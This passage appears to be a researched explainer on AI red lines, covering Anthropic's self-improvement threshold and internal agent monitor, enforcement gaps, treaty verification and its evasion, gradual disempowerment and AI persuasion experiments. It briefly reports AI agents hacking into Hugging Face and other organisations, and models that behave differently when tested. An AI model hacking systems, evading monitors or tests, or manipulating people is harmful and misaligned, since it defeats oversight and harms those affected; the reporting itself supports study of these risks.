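A day earlier, in the safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

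Acting on expected progress leaves more time to prepare than waiting for several generations of models to confirm a doubling. But it is unclear what outside review the announcement obliges Anthropic to get. Its policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If no current model does, Anthropic could argue that this review is not yet required, even though the company as a whole has met the threshold.

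### What changed, and what did not

The clearest change was that outsiders learned more. METR gained what it called unprecedented access, and investors and the public learned that Anthropic believed it had met the threshold. This change was not entirely due to the threshold, since McCandlish said the company had arranged METR's work earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

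Rodriguez says Anthropic planned to have its extra security and monitoring in place by the time it reached the line. Some of the monitoring was already running in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect. Business Today reports that the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. But on 5 November McCandlish was still promising to announce new safety and security steps "in the coming weeks", along with the company's own analysis of its pace.

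Anthropic continued with its commercial plans. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before announcing that it had met the threshold. In the same filing as the announcement, it set a price range for its shares and disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

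These plans are in tension with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" at which AI capabilities improve. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's original prospectus to mean that automating its own research is the core of its business plan, and that the company would lose to rivals if that effort failed.

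The critic Nathan Calvin has cited Anthropic's chip-design team, its spending on computation and its weaker promises to stop as evidence that it is hastening the danger. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions in the other direction, including a delay to Mythos and strict filtering of biological information. Those decisions show that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that the threshold on self-improvement has slowed it down.

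Anthropic says that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company as part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier". Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

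### One threshold for every company?

To slow down together, companies would need to agree on when to do so, and their definitions have differed widely. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 set its "critical" level at a superhuman AI researcher, or at AI that for several months sustained a pace of producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress from historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. A doubling of speed would therefore meet Anthropic's main numerical test but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Whether it reached Google's first level would depend on how Google interpreted "substantially".

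Civil-society signatories of the *Statement on RSI 2026*, which AI Safety Connect published on 24 September, ask instead for one independently verified threshold. This would stop each company from choosing the definition that suited it. It would also give rivals a common point at which to act, like the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

But a shared number would need a shared baseline. If the rule were "twice your own past rate", a company that had been slow might cross it while catching up, and a leader that had always been fast could make more progress without crossing it. If the rule compared every company with the industry as a whole, the choice of data could decide the result, as the gap between METR's 1.9 and 1.4 suggests. Verification would also have to work at companies less willing than Anthropic, which invited METR in but still withheld some information it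 considered too sensitive.

Some researchers think that any fixed threshold would come too early. A participant from a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that AI might reach a near-term capability threshold and the result might be "not that big of a deal". A ban would then have blocked useful progress needlessly. METR's review gives this view some support, since it judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though they might have crossed the line. But an early-warning line is meant to be reached while the risk is still low.

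A ban on automated AI research could also block safety work. Anthropic intends to use AI to search its development logs for threats, and in one week in July about 12% of the computation behind its AI-driven research went to safety. A limit on the overall pace of progress would let companies keep using AI for safety work and cut other uses. But it would be harder to write into law, because progress depends on chips, staff and ideas as well as on AI.

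Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Another participant warned that a red line set too early could hold back beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless. At Anthropic, the share of research work led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, less time than most legislatures take to pass a law.

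## Who would enforce a red line, and how would a breach be found?

Anthropic wrote its own threshold on self-improvement, decided for itself when it had met it and chose its own response. If a red line is to bind companies that would rather ignore it, other people have to do those jobs. Enforcement has four parts:

- Duty: a particular person or organisation must do something or refrain from it.
- Detection: somebody is likely to notice if they break the rule.
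- Authority: a public body can investigate them and order them to stop.
- Consequence: breaking the rule costs them more than obeying it.

A rule can fail if any one of these is missing. Drivers soon ignore the speed limit on a road without cameras or patrols, however large the fine. Detection is the part that rules on AI most often lack.

### The EU's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to having all four parts. The duty falls on anyone who sells, deploys or uses a banned system. The bans in force since February 2025 include social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

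The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office handles general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle other AI systems.

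If a city council used a small firm's software to score its residents, the case would go to a national regulator, which might not be ready for it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Detection depends largely on people complaining to the authorities, going to court or using a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that gives the AI Office, or any other dedicated AI regulator in their sample, the job of monitoring for breaches. But a resident who is refused a service may never learn that software scored her, and so have no reason to complain.

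No fine under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office took its first formal step on 29 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

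A new Article 5 ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta the same day using a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of fines does not show that the Commission is unwilling to impose them, though it does face political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances."

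In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a former rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The Act already required developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues argue that this duty is hard to enforce because, without a fixed deadline, it is unclear when a company is late.

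Days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026). The victims of a break-in might notice it, but if a company discovers in its laboratory that a model can design a pathogen, outsiders would see no sign of it.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Outside the EU, the gaps are wider. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped: 90 on what people do with AI, 24 on what a system can do and 13 on outcomes. About half of the 90 use prohibitions are in binding law, and about half specify some way to detect a breach. Of the 24 capability prohibitions, only about a fifth are binding and about two-fifths specify a way to detect a breach.

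Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the rest rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. The published percentages imply that only about eight prohibitions specify an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a Japanese ministry that checks what it buys.

The strictest prohibitions have the least monitoring. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detection, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, whereas conditional bans usually belong to a regulatory system that already has supervisors.

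Someone has to look for a banned AI capability, because it has no victim until someone uses it. A red line against such a capability therefore needs to explain how breaches will be found, whereas a law against murder does not need to explain how the police will find out about a death.

There are also few rules to enforce on the most extreme risks. The researchers found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking, although they left out military and national security law. No prohibition specified a capability level that would trigger it.

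Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order a company to change anything.

### American state laws

In the United States, states have passed the main laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

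New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and incident reports, but it requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois has enacted a law too. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by the lawmakers behind all three, describes them as the strongest state laws of this kind.

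SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. Neither law lists capabilities that no model may have. If a company's framework promised a pause at a certain level of hacking ability, and the company reached that level and carried on, California's attorney general could sue. But the company could also revise the framework beforehand and publish its reasons, so it still controls the limit. The penalty is also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the fuller duties begin, compared with the EU's 7%.

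Schwab and colleagues also cite research showing that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses. A company whose model almost escaped from a test environment might therefore not have to report it, even though a regulator could at that point still prevent the next attempt.

The laws' sponsors want more than disclosure. On 3 September Bores and colleagues called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but said the framework should not replace legislation.

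### Promises, contracts and private inspectors

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies joined President Trump in signing a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

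Outside auditors could improve detection a good deal, but they will be in place a month before the standards arrive in January. Until then, they can check whether a company follows its own procedures but will have no common measure of whether those procedures are good enough. Even with the standards, an auditor who finds a serious fault will have no power under a voluntary accord to stop a release. The consequence will depend on whether the finding becomes public and whether the White House objects.

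Governments can use contracts to enforce requirements without a new law. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires sellers to show that their systems meet set requirements before release and again after a major update, according to Schwab and colleagues. A company that refuses loses the sale. This works only on companies that want to sell to the government, and it does not protect anyone from systems the government never buys.

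In its dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic was a seller trying to limit its buyer. It could refuse to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but it had no authority over the department. A supplier would find it hard to check how soldiers used its model on a secret network, and if it withdraws, the military can look for a supplier with fewer conditions. A limit in one company's contract is therefore a poor substitute for a law that binds the buyer.

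Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a scheme in which governments would decide what level of risk was acceptable, then license private organisations to develop the technical tests, examine each model and certify the ones that passed. An AI company that failed certification could lose its licence to operate. The Future Society reports that participants pointed to UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, as evidence that this can work on a large scale.

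The scheme would have all four parts of enforcement, and governments could draw on specialists they might struggle to hire. Its weak point is that if AI companies choose and pay their certifiers, strict certifiers may lose business to lenient ones. A government could reduce this problem by assigning the certifiers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Some of the necessary organisations already exist. METR and Apollo Research test models before release under voluntary agreements, though evaluators report inconsistent access and deadlines of only days. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in their sample that required such outside testing.

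### Does existing international law already apply?

National rules may not apply abroad, and are much harder to enforce there when they do. Some international lawyers think states already have much of the law they need. An article in Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force and the laws of war to all kinds of weapons, and argues that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new developments. On this view, a state that used AI to make a biological weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention just as it would if its scientists had worked without AI.

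Relying on an existing treaty gives states a duty much sooner than a new treaty could, but breaches are then only as likely to be found as they already are under that treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who can visit any facility in a member state at short notice, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Neither convention assigns anyone to test AI models, and a company that builds a dangerous model without intending to make a weapon may not have broken either.

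Other lawyers want new rules. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that company leaders' own warnings make international efforts to regulate AI urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026) write in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and release the most advanced models in ways that independent auditors can check.

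ICT4Peace (2026) proposes keeping the binding part of an AI treaty small. Its precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set common rules for the few banks that could bring down others around the world, and each country kept regulating its other banks as it chose. The binding rules would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for systems above a threshold of computation and capability. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit, although these would be among the sites states most want to keep secret.

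### Finding the chips

Most proposals for checking an AI treaty start with hardware, because training a leading model takes many specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into keeping known data centres within the rules, tracking new chips and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a treaty's limits become stricter.

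New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

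The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. There are about 20.2 million, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table measures size in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

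| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Can a satellite pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of that size | Usually |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | No |

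One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

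Whether a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations. By then, someone would probably have found the site or the chips would be obsolete. A site with 1,000 such chips would need only 29 days to reach 10²⁴.

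A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so governments would have to lower the limit over time to cover the same danger. Eventually the limit would apply to sites that look no different from a supermarket in satellite images.

### Checking what a known data centre does

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to find out whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or just to answer customers' questions. The owner will not want to show them its software, and each side may distrust chips that the other controls.

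*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way round this. A device records a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving the site. The operator separately declares what work it did. If the inspector later asks about a period, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. If it does, the inspector can be satisfied that the site did no undeclared work. The method does not show whether the declared work was allowed.

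Inspectors could also rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the declared work were false, and a rerun always exposed a false declaration, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false declaration.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, some on the chips, some on equipment outside them and some on staff. A cheat has to defeat all six layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Building and installing this hardware would take time, so governments that might want a treaty later have a reason to pay for it now.

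A treaty might limit what models can do as well as how much computation goes into them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes certified model evaluations among the things states would want to verify. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, which they could do by comparing fingerprints of the two. They would also face all the problems of testing, including models that behave differently when they detect a test.

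### What inspectors would struggle to see

Research on better algorithms is much harder to police than large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 GPUs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

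Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore focuses mostly on people, perhaps tens of thousands of whom have the skills to advance the most powerful models. His 28 candidate methods include interviews, search warrants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut research on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

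Some of these methods would be intrusive, and he includes lie detectors, which have not been shown to work for screening. The approach could also become less effective as AI systems take over research, because software is easy to copy and does not report its employer. If inspectors could find these systems, they could monitor them more closely than human researchers without the same legal objections.

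A company's internal use of AI is hidden for a simpler reason. A regulator can buy access to a product and test it, but can't do this with a model used only inside the company. METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models because the company let it in. One alternative on Scher's list is to place full-time auditors inside the main developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI auditors would help most with companies that the authorities already know about, and not at all with a secret government project.

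The hardest thing to verify may be whether a human truly decides, as the Athens participants warned. A log can prove that an officer pressed a button 11 seconds after an AI system recommended a strike, but not that she thought about it. An inspector could insert deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the officer rejected, but no army is likely to let a rival's inspector do that. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

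### Would rivals accept inspection?

Sceptics doubt that the United States and China would let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres. An inspector could steal secrets, and a state that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept inspections. Schwab and colleagues cite the think tank Chatham House, which argues that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

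One reply is that some checks need little or no permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten methods and separates those a state can use from outside, such as satellites, from those that need access. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed this kind of outside monitoring and forbade each side to interfere with it. The reply is convincing for very large data centres, but not for algorithms or small sites.

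Supporters also point out that states have accepted intrusive inspection before. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up the right to refuse a short-notice inspection anywhere on their territory. But no member has demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how a great power would respond to one. Chemical weapons were also less valuable to the states that gave them up than advanced AI is to its developers. The fingerprinting methods may be a better option than inspection, because they are designed to reveal less.

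The two governments' own agreements are still far from this. The AI hotline they agreed to set up in September would let each explain an accident to the other, but not inspect the other's laboratories. Lee Jae-min, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that emergency measures may be the minimum rivals can agree on for now.

Somebody would also have to respond once a breach was detected. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries outside the agreement. The definition of "reasonable" would matter a great deal if such a country had nuclear weapons.

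Other countries could impose consequences without waiting for the great powers. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that states such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests that Washington might retaliate, so these states have reason to act together. Losing access to several large markets would hurt a company that depends on sales abroad but have little effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

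## What are gradual harms, and how strong is the evidence for them?

A gradual harm may leave inspectors nothing to search for, whereas a hidden data centre is in one place and somebody broke a rule by hiding it. For example, a local newspaper might start using AI to summarise council meetings. The summaries are good, so its only political reporter stops going. Three years later the software leaves out a vote to sell a public park, and nobody at the newspaper notices because the reporter wasn't at the meeting.

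None of these decisions was unreasonable, and the software may have made fewer mistakes than the reporter did. The harm comes from repeating a small change until the person who could have caught a mistake is gone. Feedback can speed this up. Someone who gets used to a flattering chatbot may find friends' advice irritating, turn to the chatbot more often, and then find the friends even more irritating.

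Small effects do not always add up to large ones, though. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot moves someone's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. Over many conversations, the total shift approaches 2/(1 − r) points, which is 4 points if half survives each time and 20 if nine-tenths does. Most experiments measure the size of a single effect, but the danger also depends on how quickly effects fade and how soon people are exposed again.

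### Three theories of accumulating harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. For example, a country might get through a large cyberattack if people trust official announcements, but not if years of AI-generated fakes have led them to ignore those announcements.

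Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She also describes how trouble spreads through connected systems. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and one failed power station can overload others. This helps explain how harms that people usually class as social or ethical, such as manipulation and surveillance, could become existential. But she doesn't say where the critical threshold lies, so nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or just has many problems.

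In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that does not require a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Citizens influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying to, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

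If AI did most of the work, that second kind of influence would shrink, even if no AI system sought power. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. A business that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose customers to faster competitors.

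In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities. The milder outcome would be harder to recognise as a harm, because incomes and economic growth could both look healthy.

The theory assumes that AI will replace human labour almost everywhere. One reason to doubt this is that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do those too. Economists can track the labour share, and a long fall would support the theory, although it could have other causes.

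Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest claim in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that safety assessments concentrate on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single outputs, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, so a content check would pass it. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep supplying them.

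In research on social media, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. Another study found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. An average across all the adolescents could hide harm to a minority.

Chatbots might create a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to each objection and may remember what worked last time. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. Adaptation can also help people, as when a good tutor remembers a pupil's mistakes and adjusts to them.

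### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit leave out how people would react. He argues that in their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Past resistance to new technology suggests that people would push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win protection from AI.

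People also act on what they expect AI to do, so resistance could begin long before the technology is powerful enough to displace them. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity", a break in society's development caused by the mere prospect of advanced AI. He expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's stronger protections for workers, for instance, might soften the effects of job losses that might cause open conflict elsewhere.

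This objection is good where the harm is visible, because people know when they have lost their jobs and can organise. It is weaker where part of the harm is that people don't notice what they are missing. The newspaper's readers have no reason to protest about a vote they never heard of. Resistance may also be weak because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the companies that gain from AI could use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

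Jedlička also does not claim that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. If he is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but violent conflict is one of the alternatives.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Experiments have produced much more evidence on persuasion than on the collapse of societies. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, because people can change their minds for good reasons. Manipulation, by contrast, exploits someone's vulnerabilities or hides its purpose. Most experiments measure persuasion, so they show how much influence a manipulator might have rather than how much manipulation takes place.

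*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved towards the model's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

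The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models told to do this shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points, and never more than 1. This is evidence against the popular fear that AI will win elections by exploiting each voter's particular weaknesses. But the models had at most a short profile of a stranger and a few minutes to use it, so the result is weak evidence about how much an assistant could influence someone who has confided in it for three years.

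Only 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Models apparently persuaded people by making many claims, and the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce more errors.

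Small AI systems can be persuasive. The researchers trained a scoring model to predict which of several possible replies would shift a person's opinion most. When a small, freely available model used these scores to choose its replies, its effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that was far more expensive to build.

### Can AI persuade better than people?

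*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

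| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

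The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. This cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so its advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a short time. Participants were poor at spotting errors, and whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

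One of the Global Call's examples of a red line concerns mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts. AI is now more persuasive than human experts in text, but this doesn't show that anyone is using it to manipulate large populations.

The effect also faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

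With these figures, the formula for accumulated shifts predicts that if 40% of a 10-point effect survives for a month, a conversation every month would eventually produce a shift of about 17 points. If only 15% survives until the next conversation, the total would be less than 12 points. Occasional conversations would therefore add little to the effect of a single one, while weekly or daily ones might add a lot. The formula assumes that the effects of repeated conversations simply add up, which the experiments did not test. People might instead get bored with the arguments, or start to defend the new opinion as their own.

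### Getting people to act

A changed opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, a roughly seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points respectively.

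The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information was among the best ways to change people's minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. A regulator who tracked only opinions could therefore miss an AI campaign that worked by mobilising one side's supporters.

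AI also did well at raising money. In the experiment with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

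All these actions required little of the participants, and the researchers paid them to take part. It may be much harder to persuade a stranger to give £200, or to have the conversation at all.

### From a changed opinion to a changed election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Two months before the US vote, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AIhub, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

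The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results do not depend on hiding this from them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots got more facts wrong when they argued for right-wing positions. If both sides used the same model, one side's voters would hear more falsehoods even if nobody intended it.

A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people regard a candidate does not mean that 3.9% of them will vote differently. Even if a chatbot does change votes, it has to reach enough people to affect the result. Suppose a constituency has 100,000 voters, a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those switch sides. The campaign has then changed 60 votes, which could decide a very close race but would make no difference in most. The rival campaign can also use a chatbot, and conversations held months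 before polling day may have lost most of their effect by then.

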